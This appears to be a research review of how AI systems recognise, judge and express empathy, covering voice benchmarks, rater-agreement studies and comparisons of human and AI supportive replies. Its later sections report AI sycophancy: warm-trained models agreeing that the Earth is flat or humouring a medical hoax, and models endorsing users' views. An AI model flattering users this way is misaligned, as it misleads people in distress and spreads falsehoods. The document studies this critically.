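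Barrett also took part in a study of professional actors, which is directly relevant to emotion labels taken from the instructions given to actors. Northeastern Global News' *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* reports that the actors portrayed the same emotion with different expressions, and that similar expressions didn't reliably go with the same emotion. If each emotion had its own expression, actors should scowl when portraying anger and not when portraying other emotions.

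The main reply is that faces still carry a lot of information about feelings, even if expressions and feelings don't match one to one. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analysed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly from people in North America, Europe and Japan, who also reported what they felt. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of these self-reports, despite "massive individual differences in experience". A smaller study, *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context*, found a weaker link. Reported feelings predicted only three of the 20 facial movements it examined.

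The review and the reply are compatible, because a pattern can be clear across 45,000 reactions and still be a poor guide to one person's face in a job interview. Watching a video is also simpler than having a conversation, where people smile out of politeness. The review is about faces, so it doesn't show that voices are equally ambiguous, but a listener's label for a voice also needs to be checked against the speaker's own report.

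### AEQ-Bench: the same words in a different tone

*AEQ-Bench* (Luo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models take account of how something is said. Each of its 1,885 items combines a recording of a human voice with a short written background. The recordings come from the TV series *Friends*, from podcasts and YouTube, and from speakers who recorded the same sentences in several emotional tones. GPT wrote the backgrounds, and three annotators revised the roughly 30% that didn't make sense.

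In some items, the recording stays the same while the background situation changes. For example, "Then just give him some money" could be about a struggling relative or a political candidate. In others, the words and situation stay the same, but the speaker sounds amused, angry, disgusted or neutral. "Sometimes you really need to quarrel to solve problems" calls for a different reply when said angrily than when said calmly.

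The models adapted much more to the background than to the tone. A model judge rated how far each model's replies varied, from 1 (identical) to 6 (well adapted to each case). GPT-4o's audio version scored 4.85 when the background of a *Friends* recording changed, but only 2.17 when the tone changed, which means little changed except the wording. Eight of the nine models scored below 3.1 for changes of tone. Qwen-Audio scored 4.63, but it often analysed the recording instead of replying to the speaker. The comparison isn't exact, because the background and tone items come from different recordings.

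Twelve university students also rated spoken replies from five of the models as good, fair or poor. The researchers counted two raters as consistent on a pair of replies if both ranked them in the same order, both graded them equally, or one graded them equally and the other graded them only one step apart. By this rule, the students agreed 86.5% of the time on how supportive the voices sounded. The rule is very lenient, because two people choosing grades at random, with each grade equally likely, would count as consistent 63% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of about 0.64. The students' intraclass correlation for the same quality was 0.86, so they seem to have agreed fairly well.

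As a judge, GPT-4o was consistent with the students 88.7% of the time under a similar rule. But on a five-point scale, a model that listened to the replies was consistent with people only 43% of the time. The students preferred the delivery of two Qwen models to GPT-4o's, while the better model judges tended to prefer GPT-4o's. Some of those judges were Qwen models themselves, so favouritism alone doesn't explain this. Written descriptions of the voices didn't solve the problem, because they made machine speech sound warmer than people found it, or colder when the researchers asked for objectivity.

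Nobody in AEQ-Bench could report what they had felt in the situations described, because GPT generated those situations after the recordings were made. The test can show that a model ignores an angry tone, but not that its reply would have helped an angry person.

### Real World VoiceEQ: emotion in live voice systems

Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) tested voice systems on a much larger scale in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, also called Real World VoiceEQ. They work for Hume AI, which sells voice AI and evaluations of other companies' voice models. The test appeared in July 2026 and uses about 834,000 human ratings. At least three people rated each clip without knowing which system had produced it. Most ratings are of generated speech and cover qualities such as expressiveness and whether a voice stays recognisably the same. About 48,000 are of conversations with voice agents.

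Hume AI's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026) gives the example of a bank's voice agent asking a customer whether they recognise a suspicious payment. A confident "yes" and a hesitant one look the same in a transcript but should lead to different replies. To see whether systems used tone, the company tested 15 of them with the audio and with only a transcript, and had people rate the replies. On nine naturalistic scenarios, four systems did better with the audio, ten did worse and one did the same. On ten scripted scenarios, ten did better and five did worse. Nine systems switched direction between the two sets.

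With so few scenarios and no significance tests, these results can't show which systems respond well to a voice. They do suggest that access to a voice doesn't guarantee a better response to it. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four commercial systems on tasks where both words and delivery carry meaning, and its title suggests a similar conclusion.

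One of the rankings also raises doubts about the test. The highest score for responding to emotionally ambiguous speech, 3.36, went to a system that processes speech in stages, typically by transcribing it before a language model writes the reply. OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, which takes in speech directly, scored 3.34. If a system can come first while working mainly from a transcript, either the words revealed more about the emotion than the researchers intended or the raters didn't penalise replies that ignored the tone.

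A separate part of the test measured how well models recognise emotion in recordings. The best model chose the correct label out of 48 for only 22.7% of 150 clips. When models had to choose which of two clips expressed a given emotion more strongly, the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 88.5% of the time. Guessing would score about 2% on the first task and 50% on the second, but the gap remains wide after correcting for this. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the scores are roughly 0.21 and 0.77. Many of the 48 labels are close in meaning, so a model may recognise the emotion but choose a similar label. The reference labels came from human annotators, not from the speakers. Without a score for other human listeners, there is no way to judge how poor 22.7% is.

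The researchers also compared seven model judges with human raters. For the expressiveness of generated speech, the average correlation was 0.47, but it fell to 0.25 after they removed tasks whose text or instructions made the intended emotion obvious. Much of the agreement had apparently come from the words. A developer who used such a judge to train a more expressive voice could end up rewarding emotional scripts read in a flat tone.

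Hume AI concludes that human evaluation "remains essential", but it sells human evaluation, which is a reason for caution. However, none of its own products were among the speech generators and voice agents it ranked. Luo and colleagues, who work at universities and at Huawei, also found that model judges were unreliable on finer differences in delivery.

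## Experts, crowdworkers and models rating the same supportive conversations

Written conversations should be easier for a model to judge than voices. In a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026, Kumar and colleagues had three experts, a pool of crowdworkers and three language models answer the same questions about the same 200 written conversations. According to Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), models can judge empathy "almost as well as human experts" and much better than non-experts. The published figures support a weaker version of this claim.

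### The four rating schemes

In each conversation, one side describes a problem and the other tries to help. The researchers took 50 conversations from each of four collections, each with its own rating scheme.

| Scheme | Conversations | Questions | Scale | Crowdworkers per conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empathetic Dialogues | Short chats between paid workers, one of whom described a situation matching a given emotion | 3 | 1 to 5 | 2 |
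| EPITOME | A post in a Reddit mental-health forum and one reply | 3 | 0 to 2 (none, weak, strong) | 1 |
| Perceived Empathy | A spoken account of a personal situation and one written reply | 9 | 1 to 7 | 2 to 4 |
| Lend an Ear | Four-minute chats in which a person comforted a language model playing someone with trouble at work | 6 | 1 to 5 | 2 to 11 |

Only one of the three Empathetic Dialogues questions is about empathy. The other two are about whether the replies were on topic and easy to understand. EPITOME measures whether a reply expresses warmth, explores the person's feelings and communicates an understanding of them. Perceived Empathy measures how much a reply would make the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen, and how much emotional support, practical advice and effort it contained. Lend an Ear, which the researchers designed themselves, covers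 three things a supporter should do (validate emotions, encourage the person to say more, and paraphrase to show understanding) and three to avoid (giving unsolicited advice, shifting the focus to themselves, and dismissing emotions).

The experts were three of the paper's authors. Two are senior professors of communication, and the other is a junior scholar who trained with one of them. For three of the collections, the researchers reused the crowd ratings from the original studies. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the main results use only Gemini's ratings.

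### Questions on which the experts agreed

The researchers calculated a weighted kappa for each of the 21 questions. Between pairs of experts, the median was 0.58. To compare the experts with Gemini and the crowd, the researchers took the middle of the three expert ratings for each answer. The median kappa was 0.60 for Gemini and 0.33 for the crowd. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but its figures for the individual questions have a median of 0.33.)

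Two EPITOME questions with similar wording produced very different levels of agreement between experts. The three pairs of experts had agreement scores of 0.74 to 0.84 on "Does the response make an attempt to explore the seeker's experiences and feelings?" Two of those pairs had scores of only 0.26 and 0.29 on "Does the response communicate an understanding of the seeker's experiences and feelings?"

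| What raters judged | Between experts (median pair) | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Exploring feelings (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging the person to say more (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Unsolicited advice (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Warmth (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
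| Relevance (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Showing understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Communicating understanding (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Kumar and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much raters can see directly in the text. Raters can see a question or a piece of advice, but to decide whether a reply communicates understanding, they have to work out what the person felt, whether the supporter grasped it and whether the words conveyed it. Transcripts don't record intentions, so raters have to guess at them, and their guesses differ.

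This explanation doesn't fit every question. Experts agreed well (kappa 0.64 to 0.78) on how much effort the responder had put into writing, even though they couldn't observe it directly. They may have judged it by length and detail. They agreed poorly (0.11 to 0.41) on whether the replies were easy to understand, perhaps because most were, and kappa can be low when ratings vary little.

The 21 questions also measure far fewer than 21 things. In the experts' ratings, eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions largely overlapped, as did all three in Empathetic Dialogues. Each of these questions had a variance inflation factor above 10, which means that the answers to the other questions in the same scheme accounted for more than 90% of the variation in its answers. A judge who formed one general impression of a reply could do well on all eight Perceived Empathy questions, which make up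 more than a third of the questions used to calculate each median.

### Crowdworkers' generous ratings

Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one Lend an Ear chat, a supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One crowdworker agreed, but three others took it as validating the person's emotions, encouraging them to say more, or showing understanding.

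In 48% of the chats that the experts rated as dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding instead. No two experts disagreed in this way. The comparison slightly favours the experts, because up to 11 crowdworkers rated some chats, and a larger group is more likely to include a stray rating.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers give credit for good intentions. They also mention lack of effort and training as possible reasons for the gap. Training alone didn't close the gap in EPITOME, where crowdworkers had up to an hour of training but still agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other on whether a reply explored the person's feelings.

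Generous scoring lowers kappa even when raters can tell good replies from bad ones. Suppose two groups' ratings have a correlation of 0.5, and each group's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If the groups have the same average, weighted kappa is 0.5. If one group's average is two points higher, weighted kappa falls to about 0.21, although the correlation is unchanged. The crowdworkers' kappa of 0.33 therefore partly reflects leniency, and it may understate how well they can pick the better of two replies.

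Models can be lenient too. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four model judges with three people who had psychiatric training, using replies to 1,000 mental-health conversations. On average, the models rated empathy 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the people did on a five-point scale. The models ranked the nine systems that wrote the replies in much the same order as the people did, with a consistency of 0.84 to 0.91. But the consistency figures come from averages over all the conversations, so they don't show that a model can judge a single reply.

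### How close the models come to an expert

Gemini's 0.60 is not comparable with the experts' 0.58. The experts' figure measures how well one person agrees with another, each with their own quirks, while Gemini's measures how well it agrees with the median of three ratings. Taking the median removes many of those quirks, which makes Gemini's agreement look higher.

On the EPITOME question about communicating understanding, Gemini matched the experts' middle rating at 0.59, even though the median agreement between pairs of experts was only 0.29, which makes the question look almost unusable. Two of the three experts agreed with each other at 0.62, but the third agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29. When two experts give the same rating, that is the middle rating, whatever the third expert gives.

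The reasoning behind the Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough idea of the size of this advantage, if kappa is treated as a correlation. When single experts agree at 0.58, an equally good fourth expert should agree with the average of the three at:

0.58 × √(3 / (1 + 2 × 0.58)) = 0.68

Using the middle rating instead of the average lowers this to about 0.66. Gemini scored 0.60, so it was probably a somewhat worse judge than a fourth expert would have been. By the same reasoning, Gemini's agreement with a single expert would be a little over 0.5, compared with 0.58 between experts.

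The study's supplement also points to lower agreement, with medians of 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude and 0.40 for GPT-4o when the models received scored examples. The caption doesn't make clear whether each model was compared with the experts' middle rating, or with each expert separately before taking the median. Either way, GPT-4o fell well short of the agreement among experts. The alternative annotator test by Calderon and colleagues would be a fairer comparison, and three experts are enough to run it.

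Gemini also received more guidance than the crowdworkers. Its prompt contained a long guide to empathic communication and three examples with scores from the experts. In the guide's first example, someone says they have been "feeling so detached from everything lately", and one of the Lend an Ear test conversations printed in the supplement opens with almost the same line. The guide also criticises a suggestion to go back to yoga, which the supporter in that conversation makes too. This overlap could have raised the model's scores on Lend an Ear, but it can't explain the model's results on the other three schemes.

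The most worrying result is for dismissing emotions, because a company checking a support chatbot would especially want to catch dismissive replies. Pairs of experts agreed on this at 0.35 to 0.51, but Gemini agreed with them at only 0.17, and in the supplement no model got above 0.14. The crowd also did better than Gemini on warmth, relevance and ease of understanding.

The researchers propose checking AI companions as one use, but people wrote the supportive messages in all 200 conversations. The results may not apply to AI companions, because Bavaresco and colleagues found that models agreed less with people about machine-written text.

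In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested model judges on AI replies to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the replies, and two raters from a university counselling programme scored 60 of them for soothing (comforting the person), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the person's view of what happened or who was to blame).

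| Raters compared | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One expert and the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Experts' average and Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Experts' average and Qwen3.8-Max | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Experts' average and untrained raters' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

On soothing, both models fell short of the experts' agreement with each other, even though being compared with an average gave the models an advantage. On endorsing, the models seem to have done better than the experts, but Chi and colleagues warn against that interpretation. The untrained raters' average also slightly exceeded the experts' figure for endorsing, although individual untrained raters hardly agreed with one another on it (0.08).

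A wider review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), found similar results. The correlations between model judges and experts in 13 studies ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The lower correlations were mostly for open-ended counselling and complex clinical texts.

### Expert agreement as a benchmark

On method, Kumar and colleagues mainly argue that researchers should compare a model's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other, instead of treating the experts' combined rating as the truth and counting the model's errors. Error counts can mislead on a rating scale. F1, which AttuneBench used for emotion tags, doesn't measure how far apart two ratings are. Researchers can reduce the scale to yes or no, but the result then depends on the cut-off. In one comparison of an expert's and the crowd's ratings of how accepted a reply would make someone feel, F1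 ranged from 0.45 to 0.95 across cut-offs.

Comparing experts also shows which questions need rewriting. Gemini's ratings tended to agree with the experts' on the questions where the experts agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.67 across the 21 questions, against 0.17 for the crowd). In Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026), Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, says that model judges are "only as reliable as the framework is". These results broadly fit that claim, except on dismissing emotions.

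The benchmark depends on which experts take part. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented mental-health messages on eight scales. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences, but their agreement was still very low. Intraclass correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, with 0.20 for empathy.

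Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different ideas of good care. One looked first for possible harm, another asked whether the reply would encourage the person to seek help, and the third focused on cultural context. They disagreed most about whether a reply made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 out of 5 on this scale, because a high mark required an explicit reminder that the writer was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help, so averaging their ratings would produce a score that reflects neither psychiatrist's standard.

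Different philosophies may not fully explain the psychiatrists' disagreement. All the replies came from AI models, and the psychiatrists' average ratings were between 3.6 and 4.2 out of 5. If few replies were poor, there was less variation in quality for the psychiatrists to agree about. Kumar and colleagues chose most of their conversations to include both strong and weak ones, which makes high agreement easier to reach.

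They call their experts' agreement a conservative lower bound, because coders in communication research usually train together until they agree well. Trained raters using another scheme for comforting messages have reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73. A short training session doesn't guarantee such agreement, as the psychiatrists' results show, but narrower questions can help. In *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots, the clinicians' chance-corrected agreement with one another was 0.77, and model judges agreed with the clinicians at least as well. The paper attributes this partly to narrower questions and a rubric that works like a flow chart. Such a rubric gets raters to apply the same standard, but their agreement isn't evidence that the standard is right.

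### Experts and the people who receive support

Most people who receive support have no training in judging it. For six of the Perceived Empathy questions, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who received the replies. The crowdworkers' ratings matched these better than the experts' did, perhaps only because crowdworkers and recipients both rate generously. The recipients mostly gave 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, so weighted kappa would be lower for the stricter experts even if they ranked the replies in the same order. The experts may also have valued different things. Comparing the rank orders would help distinguish the two explanations.

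*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, offers some support for the experts' standard. In the study, 968 people practised comforting a language model, and GPT-4o scored their conversations on the six Lend an Ear questions. The total score is the sum of the ratings for three good behaviours minus those for three bad ones, and ranges from −12 to 12. Another 150 people, with no training, then saw pairs of conversations and chose the one they thought would make someone feel more heard. They chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time when the scores differed by one point, 73% when they differed by five and 93% when they differed by ten.

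Generous ratings aren't a problem when people choose between two conversations, and here untrained people's choices largely agreed with a scheme that experts had designed. This is notable because GPT-4o had matched the experts least well in the earlier study. But the researchers chose conversations from across the range of quality, which makes the better one easier to spot. The people choosing were also onlookers, so the study doesn't show what a person in distress would have preferred.

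Chi and colleagues' results show a risk in relying on untrained people's overall impressions. The model endorsed people's views more often and offered other perspectives less often when told to act as a close friend than as a therapist. Untrained raters found both kinds of reply about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). Even when asked to look for endorsement, a majority of them missed it in 12 of the 30 instances that both experts had marked.

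Endorsing a person's view of events isn't always a fault, since someone who has been treated unfairly may need to hear that they're right. Chi and colleagues worry that a warm reply can strengthen a view that is mistaken and upsetting. A recipient who feels understood may struggle to notice this, which is a reason to ask experts as well. But the study didn't measure how the replies affected anyone's feelings or behaviour, so it can't show whether the endorsement that untrained raters missed would have done any harm.

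## Human and AI replies compared by readers and recipients

Kumar and colleagues compared different judges of the same conversations. Other researchers compare human and AI writers by showing people a reply from each to the same message and asking which is better. People have usually preferred the AI replies. How to interpret this depends on who the human writers were and whether a high rating predicts anything that matters to the person who needs support.

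### Doctors and ChatGPT

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) made this comparison famous with *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, which tested a version of ChatGPT that is now long obsolete. They took 195 medical questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors volunteer answers, and put them to ChatGPT. Three health professionals judged each pair of answers without seeing who had written which, and preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of 585 judgements. On a five-point scale of empathy, ChatGPT's answers averaged 3.65 and the doctors' averaged 2.15.

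The doctors' answers averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's 211. One person had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The doctor wrote that it sounded as if they would be fine, told them to flush the eye and gave the number for poison control. ChatGPT said it was sorry to hear about the accident, then explained how to rinse the eye, for how long, and when to get help. When the researchers kept only the longest quarter of the doctors' answers, the preference for ChatGPT fell to 62.0%. Length therefore seems to explain part of the result, though doctors who write more may also be more considerate.

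Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that the judges were co-authors of the study and that the empathy scale was unvalidated. Removing the names from the replies may also not have hidden who wrote them. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, where doctors answered questions about medicines better than ChatGPT did, three evaluators each recognised at least 69 of the chatbot's 70 answers.

The main result has held up with independent raters. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) had 1,454 American adults each read one of 65 of the original questions and one answer, imagining that they had asked the question themselves. These participants also rated ChatGPT's answers as more empathic than the doctors', by 0.56 standard deviations. Coders who knew nothing about the chatbot found more validation, more signs of listening and more collaborative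 language in its answers. The largest difference was in how hurried the answers seemed, with the doctors rated as more hurried by 1.82 standard deviations.

The 2023 result is therefore mostly evidence about brief, unpaid answers to strangers. Newer models compare well with such answers. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, doctors' replies on Reddit drew more negative ratings than replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on nine of ten qualities. GPT-5's replies drew more negative ratings for empathy than Gemini's.

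### Crisis responders as the human writers

The comparison is fairer when the human writers are asked to be compassionate. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) used ten short first-person accounts, half about good events and half about bad ones. In the first two experiments, the human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten online workers, as ranked by students and research assistants. In the last two, they came from five trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. GPT-4 wrote five replies to each account, and the researchers kept all of them.

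Readers rated the compassion of each reply from 1 to 5 and chose the better reply in each pair.

| Experiment | Human writers | Readers | Author shown? | AI's lead in compassion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Selected online workers | 54 | No | 0.58 |
| 2 | Selected online workers | 98 | No | 0.65 |
| 2 | Selected online workers | 99 | Yes | 0.27 |
| 3 | Crisis responders | 126 | No | 0.83 |
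| 3 | Crisis responders | 121 | Yes | 0.38 |
| 4 | Crisis responders | 58 | Yes | 0.50 |

In the first experiment, the AI's lead was 0.73 times the standard deviation of the gap between each reader's average scores for the AI and human replies. If those gaps follow a bell curve, about 77% of readers gave the AI the higher average. In the third experiment, readers who didn't know which reply was the AI's chose it 74% of the time, and those who did know chose it 62% of the time. The AI's lead was larger for bad events than for good ones.

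The crisis responders were not clearly better than anyone else at this task, so the comparison with them does not show that AI is more compassionate than experts. In a supplementary comparison, readers rated the selected online workers' replies as no less compassionate than the crisis responders'. Crisis responders work by telephone, where they can listen, pause and ask what happened next, and a single written reply uses little of that skill. Only five took part, and adding readers makes the ratings of their replies more precise without showing how other crisis responders would perform.

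### HEART: short replies in longer conversations

*HEART* (2026) removes the difference in length by asking both people and models for one to three sentences. Its researchers work at three American universities and at Hippocratic AI, a company that makes AI voice agents for healthcare. They took 300 partial conversations, nearly all from ESConv, the collection of support conversations that Huang and colleagues also used. Twelve people, some crowdworkers and some clinicians, wrote the next reply, three for each conversation. Sixteen models also wrote replies. Human judges then compared pairs of replies without knowing who had written them.

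The judges preferred the model's reply in 46.8% of comparisons and the human's in 35.8%, with the rest tied. Excluding ties, the models together won about 57%, but their individual results varied widely. GPT-5 topped the leaderboard with an Elo score of 1612, while the lowest-ranked model, an older version of Meta's Llama, scored 1385. Eight of the sixteen models ranked above "Best Human" (1510), an entry that appears to consist of the highest-scoring human reply to each conversation.

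The choice of human writers matters at least as much as the choice of model. The original ESConv replies, written by crowdworkers with brief training, came last at 1343. They scored 167 points below "Best Human", while the gap between "Best Human" and GPT-5 was 102 points. A study that had used only the original replies would have found a much larger advantage for AI. *HEART* also pools its crowdworkers and clinicians, so its results can't show whether the models beat the clinicians.

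*HEART* also tested models as judges. The majority of the model judges agreed with the majority of five people on 78.7% of 1,125 comparisons, while people agreed with one another on 79.5%. If the second figure compares one person with another, the models had an easier target, as Gemini did in the study by Kumar and colleagues. In that case, a sixth person would match the majority of the five between 80% and 87% of the time, depending on whether disagreement was concentrated in a few comparisons or spread evenly.

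On ambiguous pairs, where people had no clear favourite, the models' agreement with them fell to 61.3%, though another person might do no better. If opinion on a pair is really split 60–40, a sixth person would match the majority of five only about 54% of the time. It is more worrying that when the models disagreed with people, they more often favoured warm replies that could have gone to anyone, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way."

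Twenty of the 300 conversations involved a speaker who was angry or resisted help. *HEART* reports that the leading models only equalled the average human on these. People more often named the tension or set a boundary, while models repeated reassurance. This difference is plausible and would matter in real use, but 20 conversations are too few to establish it. If models won half of such conversations in the long run, their share in a sample of 20 could easily fall anywhere between 30% and 70%. The anger was also artificial, because a language model had rewritten the speakers' messages to make them hostile.

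Polaris 4.0, Hippocratic AI's own model, came second on the leaderboard with a score of 1604, which gives it an expected win rate of 49% against GPT-5. Polaris may deserve its place, since the company built it for conversations with patients, but its makers also helped to design the test, and the paper promotes the model's speed at length. The reporting is also careless. The paper gives both 16 and 18 as the number of models and both 15 and 8 as the number of human judges. It describes the human judges as working without the scoring guide in one place and using it in another. An independent group should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on the ranking.

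### Who people think wrote the reply

Most of these studies hide the author, but people who use a chatbot usually know what it is. Experiments with author labels measure how much that knowledge matters. Ruben and colleagues told some readers the truth about who had written the medical answer and misled others. The average empathy ratings, out of 5, were:

| Author named to readers | ChatGPT's answers | Doctors' answers |
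| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor | 3.65 | 2.58 |
| Chatbot | 3.30 | 2.33 |

Naming a doctor as the author raised an answer's rating by about 0.3 points, whoever had written it. ChatGPT's answers were rated about one point higher than the doctors', so they still scored higher when both were labelled correctly. (A separate analysis in the same paper puts this difference at 0.65 points, which would still be about twice the effect of the label.) These results call for some caution because 41% of the people recruited failed checks, such as remembering who the author was supposed to be, and the researchers excluded them.

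Labelling replies as human or AI matters more when the replies are closer in quality. In the experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, revealing whether a human or an AI wrote each reply cut the AI's lead by more than half. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked people to describe a difficult situation of their own, then gave them a reply. AI replies made recipients feel more heard than human replies did, but recipients felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. With accurate labels, the two effects cancelled out, and AI and human replies made people feel equally heard.

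Telling people that a human was involved doesn't necessarily stop them from rating AI advice as less empathic. In the first experiment of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants rated advice labelled "human", "AI" or "human + AI", with about 350 people per label. Empathy ratings were 0.27 standard deviations higher for "human" than for "AI", and higher than for "human + AI" by almost the same margin. The label made no difference to how easy participants found the advice to understand.

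Whether this penalty is a bias depends on what the rating is for. A developer who wants to know which wording sounds more caring should hide the author from readers. But part of the comfort in a kind message may come from knowing that a person took the trouble to write it. If so, readers who mark down an AI reply are responding to a real difference, and a test of support for chatbot users should tell readers which replies an AI wrote.

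### Choosing a source of empathy

Wenger and colleagues let people choose between a human and an AI as the source of a reply, and always told them truthfully which was which. They then ran three more experiments, varying the participants, the human writers and the situations.

| Experiment | Participants | Situations | Human writers | Human chosen | AI's lead in ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
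| 1 | 152 online participants | Imagined, bad | Undergraduates | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | Imagined, bad | Undergraduates | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 students | Imagined, good and bad | Selected online workers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 online participants | Their own | Online workers | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The last column shows points on a seven-point scale, for overall quality in the first experiment and for empathy in the others. The third experiment reused the replies collected by Ovsyannikova and colleagues. The AI's lead nearly disappeared against these better human replies, though the situations also differed.

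In the fourth and most realistic experiment, participants described six experiences from their own work, relationships and personal lives for which they would welcome empathy, and chose a human or an AI to respond to each. They knew that they would receive real replies to two of them. ChatGPT or an online worker then wrote the replies, according to the participant's choice, and 140 people returned to rate them. The AI replies scored 0.26 points higher both for empathy and for making people feel heard.

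Wenger and colleagues call this combination of choices and ratings a paradox. It is less puzzling given that people chose whom they wanted to hear from before reading the reply, whereas their ratings reflect what they thought of the words. The preference for a human was also far from universal. In the fourth experiment, 48% of people chose the human most of the time, 26% chose the AI most of the time, and the rest split their choices evenly.

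The ratings are not a clean comparison either, because people received replies only from the source they had picked. Someone might ask a human about a bereavement and an AI about a bad day at work. The bereavement is harder to answer well, so the human reply could get a lower rating even if the two writers were equally good. Assigning the source at random would solve this but remove the choice that the experiment was designed to study.

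One argument for human empathy is that it takes effort, which shows recipients that they matter. The experiments partly support this. Participants who thought a writer had made more effort also rated the reply as more empathic, and the link was generally stronger for human writers. But participants thought the AI had made more effort than the humans, perhaps because they judged effort by the detail in the reply or answered as if the AI were a person.

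All the human writers were strangers, so these experiments can't show whether a clumsy message from a close friend would mean more than a polished one from a stranger or an AI. People also did not consistently feel more connected to the AI than to the human writers, or find its replies more authentic.

### Warmth, accuracy and flattery

Sycophantic replies, which tell users what they want to hear, can score well on some measures of empathy. In their fourth experiment, Ovsyannikova and colleagues measured how validating each reply was, and their definition of validation included agreeing with the person as well as accepting their feelings. A reply could therefore score higher by endorsing a mistaken belief.

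Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effects of training models for warmth in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*. They collected 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing its meaning or facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself and two sizes of Llama, on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer. The researchers then gave the original and warm versions the same questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

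| Questions | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Plain questions | 7.4 |
| With an emotional statement by the user | 8.9 |
| With a statement of sadness | 11.9 |
| With a false belief | 11.0 |
| With a false belief and an emotional statement | 12.1 |

In one example, a user says they are feeling down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model politely corrects them. The warm model says it is sorry they feel that way and agrees that the Earth is flat. The Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 page of the same title gives a medical example. Most models say that coughing to stop a heart attack is a hoax, but a warm model called it "an interesting response".

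Agreeing with users explains only part of the warm models' extra errors. Their error rate was about 7 percentage points higher even when the user had expressed no opinion. When the user stated a false belief, the gap grew to 11 points, so roughly 4 points came from the extra tendency to agree. The paper's summary gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is misleading as a general description, since the average on plain questions was 7.4 and no single set of questions averaged more than 8.6.

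Any additional training can harm a model, so the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This is good evidence that the warm style caused the warm models' extra errors, although the two sets of replies may have differed in more than warmth. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on one of them, so a developer who checked only those tests could have missed the problem.

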